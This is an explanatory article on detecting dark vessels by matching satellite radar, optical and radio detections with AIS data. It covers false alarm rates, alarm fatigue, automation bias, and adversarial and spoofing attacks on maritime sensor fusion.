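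An analyst needs a ship's gross tonnage to judge whether it should be broadcasting, but tonnage measures internal volume, which radar doesn't show. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds a ship in a radar image, estimates its length, width and type, and then looks up the tonnage of similar ships. On images with 10-metre pixels, the average tonnage error was 14% when the researchers supplied the ship's true dimensions, but 58% when the software estimated them.

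A ship of 400 gross tonnage needs AIS on an international voyage, but an error of 58% could make it look like a ship of about 170, which doesn't need it. A radar image can't show whether a voyage is international, so the software may also lack the information to choose the right threshold.

A ship can also transmit correctly and still be missing from the data because reception is poor. According to the seabird study, gaps can appear where there are very few ships and where there are very many. *Attention-Aware Graph Neural Network Modeling for AIS Reception Area Prediction* (2025) is about predicting where AIS reception should be possible. Such predictions could help analysts distinguish a silent ship from one that is out of range.

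### The *Kiku*'s transit of Hormuz

Shortly after 2 pm on 31 July 2026, the Greek-owned supertanker *Kiku*, loaded with crude oil from Qatar, switched off its AIS near Dubai. Its signal reappeared at 10 am the next day on the other side of the Strait of Hormuz. *How the US and Middle East allies flipped the oil script*, an August CNN report by Goldman and Egan, describes this as one of many night transits under US military escort. The ships travelled this way to avoid Iranian drones, one of which had hit the *Kiku* a month earlier without exploding.

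The *Kiku* was a dark vessel for about 20 hours, and a radar satellite passing overhead during that time would probably have produced an unmatched detection. Nothing in the CNN report suggests the voyage was illicit. Gulf oil companies had chartered tankers for these trips, and the US Navy was helping them. Iran strongly opposes the route along the Omani coast that most of these ships probably took, so an Iranian analyst might have classified the voyage differently.

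On a tracking map, the *Kiku*'s movements looked much like a smuggler's. It anchored beside another tanker off the United Arab Emirates, transferred its oil over about a week, went dark again and returned to the Gulf. Dark voyages are normally associated with sanctioned countries such as Iran, Russia and Venezuela (Fortune, 2026). According to gCaptain's *The U.S. Is Using an Iranian Smuggling Tactic* (2026), the US military oversaw scores of these ship-to-ship transfers and used drones and helicopters to guide convoys to the waiting tankers. A rule that flags a long AIS gap followed by a meeting at sea would flag both the *Kiku* and a ship evading sanctions.

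The difference lies in facts missing from the track, such as who chartered the ship and why the crew stopped broadcasting. Raghu Sharma (2026) argues in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that what matters is why a ship went dark and whether its operators can later prove they did it for security.

The dark transits also made AIS a poor guide to how much oil was moving. The US Department of Energy put the flow through the strait at 8 to 9 million barrels a day, roughly double what analysts and trackers estimated from AIS. The US government was running the escorts and had an interest in a high figure. Satellite photographs from 14 August give the department's figure some independent support, because they show rows of dots curving around the Omani coast that match no tracking data from the time. The photographs can't show how much oil the ships carried.

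The share of ships that went dark is less clear. Kpler estimated that more than 80% of oil and fuel transits over two weeks either took the Omani route or were dark, but this combined figure doesn't show how many were dark. CNN corrected its first version of the figure.

### How software matches radar with AIS

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used one of the best-documented matching methods to map shipping around the world. It works roughly as follows:

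1. Find bright spots. The software compares each pixel in a radar image with the sea around it. It flags the pixel if its brightness exceeds the local average by a set number of standard deviations, between 14 and 24 depending on the satellite and the period.
2. Remove false objects. A neural network checks each spot and estimates the object's length, with a typical error of about 22 metres. Other filters remove sea ice, wind turbines and "ghosts", which are displaced copies of very bright objects. They also remove cars, because a fast car on a coastal road can appear in the water more than a kilometre away.
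3. Estimate where each AIS ship was. A ship rarely reports at the exact moment of the image. The researchers used about 10 billion AIS positions to build 1,296 probability maps of where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a report. The software combines the maps for the reports on either side of the image.
4. Score every possible pair. The score is *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>. Here *p* is the probability value for that AIS ship at the detected position, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the chance that the ship was in the image and visible to radar, and *L*<sub>match</sub> reflects how well the reported and estimated lengths agree.
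5. Make the matches. The software accepts the best pair, removes both members and repeats until no remaining pair scores above a threshold.
6. Examine what is left. Detections without a partner are unmatched. AIS ships without a partner may have been too small for the radar, outside the image, or never at the reported position.

If the threshold in step 5 is too high, ships that broadcast are left unmatched, and if it is too low, dark vessels are matched to other ships' AIS signals. Paolo and colleagues calculated that radar should have detected about 17 million ships with AIS across all the images, and chose the threshold that produced 17 million matches. This makes the overall total plausible, but any individual match could be wrong.

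The method builds on work by Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), they estimated that ships not broadcasting AIS accounted for about 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar in late 2019 and early 2020, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands, a difference that a single global percentage would hide.

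### One false position, two errors

Matching works only if AIS positions are roughly correct. Raymaker and colleagues found that the AIS position of the *Charmous*, a bulk carrier, was displaced near Port Sudan. A radar satellite passing over at that moment would have shown the ship somewhere other than its AIS position. Software could then have reported the radar detection as a dark vessel and the AIS position as an invented one, even though there was only one ship and it was broadcasting. Its crew had probably done nothing wrong.

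The mistake can also spread to other ships. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025), a paper on matching ships in camera images with their AIS data, found that when a ship's correct AIS data are missing, software may match it with another vessel's data. Software could make the same error with radar, and the other vessel, left without its own data, might then look dark.

An analyst can sometimes pair a detected object that has no matching broadcast with a broadcast that has no ship at its reported position. If the two appear at the same time and have similar lengths, one ship broadcasting the wrong position is a simpler explanation than two separate anomalies. An invented ship would leave only the broadcast, as the supposed tanker that gCaptain reported near Hormuz in November 2026 probably would have. But when interference shifts the reported positions of hundreds of ships at once,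 as it did in the Gulf in March 2026, there may be too many possible pairs to sort out this way.

### The xView3 challenge

Before 2022, researchers had few large public datasets for training software to find ships on radar. Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) released *xView3-SAR*, a set of 991 radar images that cover 43.2 million square kilometres, mostly around Europe and West Africa. The images contain 243,018 labelled objects. Some labels come from AIS matching and automated detection, some from professional labellers who examined the images, and 39% from both.

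From August to November 2021, the US Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch used the dataset for a competition with more than 2,000 competitors. The organisers tested the finished models on 237 withheld images. Their main measure was F1, on which 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Winning model's F1 | Organisers' basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Find ships and fixed structures | 0.77 | 0.43 |
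| Find them within 2 km of shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Distinguish ships from fixed structures | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Distinguish fishing vessels from other ships | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The winning model improved greatly on the basic model, but its F1 near the shore was only 0.53. Rocks, piers and reflections from land can look like ships, and no competitor developed a specific method to deal with them. The winner's estimates of ship length were off by about 30% on average.

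The scores measure agreement with labels that are uncertain, since the labellers saw the same blurry images. They also cover ordinary images, not ones altered to fool a model. Although the organisers wanted to find dark vessels, competitors did not have to decide whether a ship was dark. AIS matching helped to produce the labels, but the competitors' models didn't have to do it.

### A global map of untracked ships

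Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues applied their method to images from 2017 to 2021 covering more than 15% of the ocean, where over three quarters of industrial activity takes place. They found about 63,300 vessels at any given moment and matched the detections against 53 billion AIS messages. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, mainly transport and energy ships.

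Paolo and colleagues call these ships "not publicly tracked", which is more accurate than "dark". Most of the untracked transport and energy vessels were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS signals poorly, so many of them may have been broadcasting normally. On every other continent, less than 20% of transport and energy vessels were untracked.

The ranges also understate the real uncertainty. They show how the result changes when the researchers vary their assumption about how common fishing vessels are, but they don't include every error in detection and matching.

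To measure how many ships the radar missed, the researchers checked whether it had detected vessels that sent an AIS position within two minutes of an image. The radar detected more than 95% of those longer than 50 metres and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate fell steeply for vessels shorter than 25 metres. The test could only include ships with AIS. Boats without it may be harder to detect if more of them are made of wood or fibreglass, which reflect radar less strongly than metal.

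False detections were harder to measure because there is no complete record of where the sea was empty. The researchers examined remote waters where they expected few ships and good AIS coverage, and found 5.4 unmatched detections per 10,000 square kilometres. Even if all of these were false, false detections would make up only about 2% of the global data. All of this water was more than 20 kilometres from land, so the estimate may not hold in a narrow strait.

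Unmatched detections are more informative when they form a pattern. West of the Korean Peninsula, the researchers found the world's highest density of fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019, most of them absent from earlier maps. Fishing peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. This is good evidence of possible illegal fishing, but it doesn't show that any particular boat broke the law.

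### What newer systems add

In 2025 Global Fishing Watch extended the global map with detections from sharper optical satellite images, which have 10-metre detail. This tripled its number of vessel detections, according to Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring*. Users can also see a small picture of each detection, as Global Fishing Watch's *Expanded Vessel Detections with Sentinel-2 Optical Imagery* explains. The pictures make false alarms easier to spot, but ordinary optical satellites would have missed the *Kiku* at night.

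Skylight, a monitoring service whose team finished fourth in the xView3 competition, processes the same type of optical image in near real time. In Skylight's *First Real-Time System for Detecting Ships in Public Optical Imagery Globally*, an official at Britain's Marine Management Organisation says the agency uses the service to look for dark vessels around remote overseas territories. The ships of interest there are typically fishing vessels 20 to 60 metres long.

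Global Fishing Watch has also added daily detections of ships' lights at night. The sensor has a resolution of only 750 metres, and the software has to filter out lightning, gas flares and moonlit clouds. This method would be of little use for finding a ship with its lights off.

Radar coverage has improved too. Taylor (2026) reports in *Radar satellite becomes operational for European Earth-observation mission* that Sentinel-1D was operational by May 2026. Its onboard AIS receiver can collect ship reports at about the same time as the radar takes an image, which should make it easier to match the two, but it can't correct a false position in those reports.

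Some researchers are trying to track dark vessels from one satellite image to the next. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports a test of matching software on the satellite CogniSAT-6. The software compares the sizes and relative positions of ships at least 60 metres long, so it can match them without AIS. In two images taken near Dakar, it found 8 of the 10 matches that AIS could confirm, and it matched one dark vessel across both images. One dark vessel is too few to establish how reliable the method is.

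Even without identifying individual ships, radar can reveal activity that AIS misses. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares the two at Russian ports. At western ports, AIS-recorded activity fell by roughly half, while a radar-based measure barely changed. At eastern ports, the two measures moved together. The researchers think ships were probably loading or unloading with AIS switched off, but they don't estimate how much trade was involved.

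GNSS spoofing could explain part of the same gap. It has repeatedly given ships near Saint Petersburg and Novorossiysk false positions, and a ship whose reported position jumps away from a port may disappear from that port's AIS record while still broadcasting. The statistical evidence for the gap is also borderline in some versions of the analysis.

A sudden change in the number of detected ships can come from the software. In March 2026, a change to the map that separates land from sea affected Global Fishing Watch's radar detections, according to the organization's *Ocean-Land Mask Update in our Synthetic Aperture Radar Data Pipeline Solved*.

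### Matching radio detections with AIS

Satellites that pick up ships' radio emissions can return to an area within hours, while a single Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its orbit only every 12 days. In their November 2026 study of matching, Grimm and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise when a radio detection came from a ship with no AIS track. They again used simulated detections with an average error of about a kilometre, and hid the tracks of 204 of the 1,022 cargo vessels.

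A first filter removed tracks that were too far from a detection in space or time. This left no candidate track for 70% of the detections from hidden ships, so the software could easily recognise that these ships had no track. The remaining 984 detections were harder because at least one other ship had passed close enough to be a plausible match.

On these harder cases, a simple nearest-neighbour rule had an AUC of 0.904. It divides the distance between a detection and a track by 6 kilometres, divides the time difference by three hours, and adds the two. The track with the lowest total is the best match, but if that total is high, it suggests that the detected ship has no track. The time difference matters because ships follow the same lanes. A ship that passed the same spot two hours before the detection matches perfectly on distance but is far away by the time of the detection. A rule that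 used distance alone had an AUC of 0.651.

The more elaborate model, a pair hidden Markov model, reached 0.852, or 0.878 with a correction for track length. It adds up the different ways a detection could fit into a ship's whole series of reports, then compares the total with a version of the model that doesn't allow a match. The researchers set some of its limits knowing how large the simulated errors were, which should have helped it, but it still did worse than a rule that needed no tuning. The extra complexity may be more useful when there are several detections of the same ship, which they didn't test.

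Both methods would probably perform worse in practice, because the simulated satellite never missed a ship or detected one that wasn't there. The test also used continuous tracks, which largely exclude ships that go silent mid-voyage, as the *Kiku* did.

### Why crowded water makes matching harder

In the simulated radio test, 64% of detections had only one candidate track, so no choice was needed. The other 36% had between two and nine, and choosing at random among them would have been right only 41% of the time. The busier the water, the more detections have several candidates. Global averages can understate this problem in busy water, because Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues found half of all vessel activity in less than 3% of the area they mapped.

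Crowding affects detection as well as matching. The radar method finds ships by comparing them with the sea around them, and a second ship nearby makes that background brighter. The detection rate therefore falls when ships are less than a kilometre apart. If the radar misses a ship, the software can then match that ship's AIS report with something else.

Other sensors have similar trouble. *Graph Learning-Driven Multi-Vessel Association* (2025) matched AIS with video without error in its example of sparse traffic, but mismatched some ships in a busy waterway where they crossed and hid one another. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025), which links AIS reports into tracks, was accurate in open water but less accurate in ports and rivers. Sometimes its first filter discarded the right track, and sometimes the method chose the wrong track from those that remained.

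*DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* (2026) used a fibre-optic cable on the seabed to pick up the sound of passing ships. In one case, the AIS track was about 709 metres from the strongest signal, and in another, several ships and several signals overlapped. The researchers call signals with no AIS explanation "AIS-silent candidates", a cautious term that allows for matching errors.

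A wrong match in a crowded lane can also make the wrong ship look dark. Suppose three tankers of similar size are sailing only a few hundred metres apart, and only two are broadcasting. Radar may show all three, and the software may correctly detect that one is silent, but it could easily pick the wrong one.

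## Why most alarms can be false even when a detector is good

Most of a detector's alarms may be false even if it flags only 1% of innocent ships. The share of ships that are deceptive, called the base rate, is so low that 1% of the innocent ships can easily outnumber all the deceptive ones.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how precision depends on it:

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

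Here *r* is the share of deceptive tracks that the detector catches, *f* is its false alarm rate and *b* is the base rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all tracks that are deceptive and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share of all tracks that are innocent and flagged.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coast guard's software checks 10,000 tracks a day, of which 10 are deceptive. It catches 90% of the deceptive tracks and flags 1% of the other 9,990. That makes 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 8%.

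The detector is still useful. It narrows 10,000 tracks to 109, including nine of the ten deceptive ones. A flagged track has about a 1 in 12 chance of being deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a track picked at random. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at the ship, but not much more.

To reach a precision of 50%, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% while still catching 90% of deceptive tracks. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more deception. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

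Other fields have the same problem. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates what would happen if blood banks tested every donation for signs of a biological attack, assuming one attack a year. A test that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 uninfected donations would produce 1,390 false alarms a year and about 3.7 true ones. If attacks were rarer, there would be fewer true alarms but no fewer false ones. Similarly, the coast guard's software would still produce about 100 false alarms on a day with no deception.

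The base rate also explains why a detector can look much better in tests than in use. The Baltic detector that Oliva and colleagues built had a precision of 76% when half of the test voyages were anomalies. If it kept the same error rates on traffic with 10 anomalies in 10,000 tracks, it would catch about 7 of them and raise about 2,200 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.3%.

### When a second check helps

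Suppose staff compare each flagged track with a radar image, and this check passes 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. On average, about 8 true alarms and 5 false ones remain, so precision rises from 8% to about 62%.

This works only if the errors are independent, meaning the radar check is no more likely to wrongly flag an innocent ship that the detector flagged than any other innocent ship. If half of the false alarms have a cause that also triggers the radar check, all 50 of those remain, along with 5% of the other 50, and precision is only about 13%.

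| Share of false alarms whose cause also fools the radar check | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| A tenth | 8.1 | 14 | 36% |
| Half | 8.1 | 52 | 13% |
| All | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |

Even a small overlap greatly weakens the check. In the last row, the check makes the results worse because it removes some true alarms and no false ones.

GNSS spoofing can make an honest ship look suspicious on two checks at once. If spoofing shifts the ship's reported position by 30 kilometres, the software flags the jump and the radar image shows no ship at the new position. An analyst looking for crews that falsify their positions seems to have two independent pieces of evidence, but both come from the same spoofed position.

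A better check would fail for different reasons than the detector does. The analyst could check whether nearby ships' reported positions jumped at the same time, or ask a patrol to read the name on the hull. Another tracking company's opinion is much less useful if it is based on the same AIS data, as may have been the case with the *MSC Antonia*.

In air traffic control, one fault caused hundreds of false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 alerts that warned of two aircraft getting too close over West Africa between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 were false.

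The system combined radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast, much as ships do with AIS. When it failed to match the two positions, it showed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. This fault caused 258 of the alerts (82%), including 29 in which both "aircraft" were false positions. Using two different sensors did not prevent these alarms because they came from the software that combined the sensors' data.

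### When conditions change

Suppose a crisis raises the coast guard detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 10%. It still catches 9 of the 10 deceptive tracks, but it now raises 999 false alarms, and its precision falls below 1%. An independent radar check would raise precision to about 14%, but if half of the false alarms also fooled that check, precision would reach only about 1.5%. At ten minutes per alert, the increase from 109 to 1,008 alerts raises the daily workload from about 18 hours to 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

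A rate of 10% is plausible, since interference affected nearly a quarter of the vessels in the Gulf region at its peak in June 2025. Software that looks for falsified positions could flag many of those ships. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on the purpose of the search, since someone looking for interference would count them as correct.

Deception may also become more common in a crisis, so precision would not necessarily fall. If 100 of the 10,000 tracks were deceptive instead of 10, the detector would raise 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, bringing its precision back to about 8%. But an analyst would not know the new base rate or the new false alarm rate during a crisis, and so could not calculate how far to trust an alarm.

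A detector's false alarm rate depends on the conditions it is used in, and fairly small changes can affect it. The detector tested in the Istanbul Strait would have had about four times the false alarm rate if its threshold had not been reset recently. Oliva and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.949 on the voyages it was trained on and 0.837 on new ones, although both sets came from the same sea and the same two years and contained the same kinds of artificial anomaly. A war would change traffic much more than the traffic differed between those two sets.

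Thresholds also depend on past traffic. Raymaker and colleagues chose their 5-kilometre limit partly because 98.5% of the differences between predicted and reported positions in their data were smaller. They required 70% of the reports in a half-hour window to be anomalous because fewer than 10% of windows exceeded that share. These choices made sense for finding interference in worldwide data, where large errors were rare. But if a coast guard were looking for dishonest crews in a strait where many ships' reported positions were displaced, a jump of more than 5 kilometres would no longer single out a suspicious ship. The tiny share of ships flagged in busy ports doesn't indicate the false alarm rate in such a strait either.

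In peacetime, perhaps one ship in a thousand might get a high anomaly score. If interference gives a quarter of the ships equally high scores, the score still correctly measures how unusual each track would have been in peacetime, but it no longer separates the few deceptive crews from everyone else.

Retraining the detector on crisis traffic would reduce the number of alarms because the displaced tracks would become part of its baseline for normal traffic. But the detector could then also give low anomaly scores to falsified tracks that resemble them, and the baseline would be out of date again when the interference stopped. Operators could remove the affected tracks before retraining, but they would first need a reliable way to identify them.

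### What frequent false alarms do to people

People who hear too many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. Ships' crews already have this problem with onboard alarms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 ships and concluded that most alarms had little practical value.

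DCN's *Alarming report reveals seafarer exhaustion* reports that fewer than half of the ships it covers kept below the recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour. Cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, presumably on average, because the article also gives a peak of 4,691 in ten minutes. Some crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the alarm circuits. These alarms concerned the ships' own equipment and operation, and many may have been technically correct, but operations room staff who get a thousand alerts a day might react similarly.

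Of the 26 West African controllers whom Diack and colleagues surveyed, 73% said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, while 27% said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. Almost three quarters said that false alerts increased their workload. None of the 315 alerts involved an actual incident, so the survey can't show whether these controllers would have missed a real incident.

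There is also good evidence against a simple "cry wolf" effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five air traffic facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. This study is more convincing than a survey because it measured what controllers did during real work.

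A false alert rate of 47% is low compared with the worked example, though. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en route centres were nuisance alerts. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that some experiments with drivers found that people complied less when false alarms were more frequent, while others found little difference.

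The air traffic controllers could watch both aircraft on radar and see a conflict developing, but many maritime analysts have no comparable way to check an alert. An analyst alerted to a ship 500 kilometres offshore may have only the AIS track that triggered the alert. Alarm fatigue is therefore probably a greater danger where people cannot quickly check an alarm for themselves.

### Following the machine and overruling it

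Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that in both cases people made the final decision to fire but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

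The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both errors in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

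In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials with correct advice. For wrong advice alone, the rates were about 8% and 18%, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

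Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The model adjusted for practice scores, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

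Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because it probably includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice.

Evidence from sonar operators is closer to maritime surveillance. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions. In three of these, software circled possible targets, with error rates modelled on those of real military systems.

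These operators rejected roughly three quarters of the software's false cues, accepting between 21% and 27% depending on the session. They also rejected between 17% and 22% of the correct cues. Fatigue did not clearly change either rate, but by the last session the operators had become more confident in their wrong answers. The software didn't make them better at the task. When they were rested, they found about 79% of the main targets with or without it.

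If analysts did equally well in the coast guard example, they would keep about 7 of the 9 true alarms and 25 of the 100 false ones. Precision would rise from 8% to about 22%. In the crisis version, with 999 false alarms, precision would be about 3%. Trained people can therefore correct many errors and still leave most of the remaining alarms false. The calculation also assumes that analysts don't make the same mistakes as the detector, and that they have as much time as the sonar operators, who had up to three hours per session.

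Ship's officers seem cautious about machine advice. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 maritime professionals and students a simulated assistant for avoiding collisions. Most said the assistant hadn't changed what they intended to do. Some worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves, or that GPS spoofing and jamming would feed the assistant false data. The assistant's advice was always correct, so the survey couldn't measure whether anyone would follow bad advice.

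People find it harder to adjust when a machine's reliability changes without warning. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified vessels with help from an automated adviser. In one experiment, the adviser's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels and then recovered. Across the experiments, the students' estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction but lagged behind the changes and never fully caught up.

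The students learned the correct answer after every vessel. A maritime analyst may wait weeks to find out whether an alarm was right, or may never find out, so they would probably take much longer to notice that a detector had become unreliable.

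## Deception aimed at the model and at sensor fusion

A false AIS position misleads a person reading a map as easily as it misleads software. In adversarial manipulation, someone exploits the software itself by altering a machine learning model's input so that the model errs, often in a way that wouldn't fool a person. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues published by the American think tank RAND, mentions a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made image-recognition software classify it as a rifle, though a person would still see a turtle.

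A neural network calculates its answer from a picture's pixel values, and the answer can depend on patterns that mean nothing to people. Changing those patterns can change the answer while the picture looks much the same.

One way to distinguish ordinary deception from deception aimed at the model is to ask whether it would also fool a careful person with the same information. By that test, GNSS spoofing, AIS falsification and disguising a boat as another kind are all ordinary deception. The categories can overlap, since someone could falsify a track and also shape it to get a low anomaly score from a particular detector.

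### The public record

No confirmed case of adversarial manipulation at sea appears to be public. The published incidents involve ordinary deception, including confirmed attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement in which explosive boats looked like local fishing craft. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) notes that some carried dummies, which could pass for a crew. That could deceive a lookout as well as a camera system.

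Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Maritime Cybersecurity*, reviewed maritime cyber incidents from 2014 to 2023. They list AIS, satellite navigation, electronic charts and radar among the vulnerable ship systems, but no machine learning models. This is weak evidence that such models are not vulnerable, because few ships relied on them for most of that period.

The closest real case is on land, where Russia began covering parked bombers with tyres in 2023. A US Central Command official named Moore later said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, according to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. A person can still see that it is an aircraft, so this comes close to adversarial manipulation. But Moore was describing a general weakness of models, and his statement doesn't establish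 that the tyres ever made a missile miss.

The lack of known cases at sea is hard to interpret. If a manipulated model misses a ship, an analyst sees nothing unusual, and a navy that discovered the trick would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders also can't tell whether the people who falsified a tanker's track meant to fool a particular detector.

### Why ordinary deception is usually easier

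A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that switching off AIS or broadcasting a false position takes much less effort than deceiving the model or sensor fusion. The RAND study, from about 2022, supports this. In its scenario, an enemy tries to hide something valuable from optical cameras, SAR and radio interception.

In one experiment, researchers who knew everything about a simple model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8% by digitally altering pictures. When they knew neither its design nor its training data, they still cut it to 18%. Models can therefore be very fragile, but someone hiding a real object can't edit the picture. They have to change the object itself, and they don't control the sensor's distance or angle. Defenders can also retrain a model against a particular trick once they discover it.

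Cruder methods sometimes worked better. In a test of software that identifies speakers from recordings, a sophisticated attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while degrading the recording lowered it to 32%. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone able to insert false information into a SAR image could also deceive people, and would have no reason to fool only the software.

The RAND study examined only hiding objects and left decoys for later work. It also noted that attacks on audio systems were becoming more practical at the time, so its conclusion may not hold indefinitely.

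In newer tests that are more relevant to the sea, Reifschneider added patterns to the hulls of uncrewed attack boats in digital pictures and ran the pictures through software for shore cameras. The patterns made the software miss a boat in up to 29% of attempts, but only 5% to 8% when the attacker had developed them on a different type of model from the one under attack. None of the 420 attempts to make a hostile boat look harmless succeeded.

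Each of those miss rates comes from fewer than 40 pictures, and nobody tried the patterns on a real boat. Earlier researchers changed a model's label for a car in more than 90% of trials, including physical trials. Reifschneider therefore doesn't conclude that changing the label for a boat is impossible.

Models that analyse ship tracks have had less testing. In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data*, Rowe, Lipow and colleagues (2024) trained several simple models to identify a ship's type from its dimensions and a summary of its movements. They then altered those data and found no major weakness. Large changes made some models much less accurate but would be easy to notice.

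The most robust model's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7%. However, the researchers tested it on altered versions of the data it had learned from, so it may partly have memorised the ships. They also left the more complex neural networks for future work. As a defence, they suggest running several different models on the same data. Well-trained models should rarely disagree about genuine data, so frequent disagreement is a warning sign.

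### Why several sensors are harder to deceive

A real ship reflects radar, shows up in photographs and may emit radio signals. Someone faking or hiding a ship has to make all of these agree. A printed pattern that misleads a camera has no effect on a radar image or an intercepted radio signal, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

For example, when hull patterns caused the camera software to miss a boat, radar could still have tracked it, and a simple check for radar tracks with no matching camera detection would have raised an alarm. Crews can make a similar check by eye. Admiralty (2025) advises them to lay the radar picture over the electronic chart and look for discrepancies, which may reveal a false satellite position.

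The protection depends on the sensors failing independently, just as a second check on a detector's alarms does.

### When sensors share a weakness

On many ships, the sensors are less independent than they look. *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, a report by Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, found that equipment such as radar and radios often takes in satellite navigation data it doesn't need for its main job, according to an extract on a gCaptain forum. The institute surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. Radar can measure another ship's distance and direction without GPS, but if software uses a false GPS position to plot that ship on a map, the ship will appear in the wrong place.

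In an older case, several ships leaving a port outside the United States suddenly lost GPS, which also cut off the data it supplied to their radar, gyrocompasses and electronic charts. The radar displays lost their collision-avoidance functions too. Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert* reports that the crews continued safely by using basic radar, magnetic compasses and landmarks.

The rule that combines the sensors can also fail. A simple majority vote, for example, gives the wrong answer if two of three sensors make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues use the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and laser sensors, and nobody was trying to deceive it. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed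 to predict that she would cross the car's path. A better rule would keep an object's history even when its label changes.

At sea, a rule that always ranks AIS above radar would accept a false position, while one that always ranks radar above AIS could drop a real wooden boat that radar barely detects.

Software can miss a deception even when every sensor is working, because it checks for the wrong thing. If a hostile boat looks like a pleasure craft, the camera and the radar both correctly report a boat, so a check that only looks for missing detections finds nothing wrong. Reifschneider tested a check that compares a boat's movement with the type the camera reports. It caught many simulated attacks that the simpler check would have missed, but it also flagged 4.9% of innocent encounters, and 12.3% of those with pleasure craft. The test used AIS tracks in place of radar, so real false alarm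 rates could differ.
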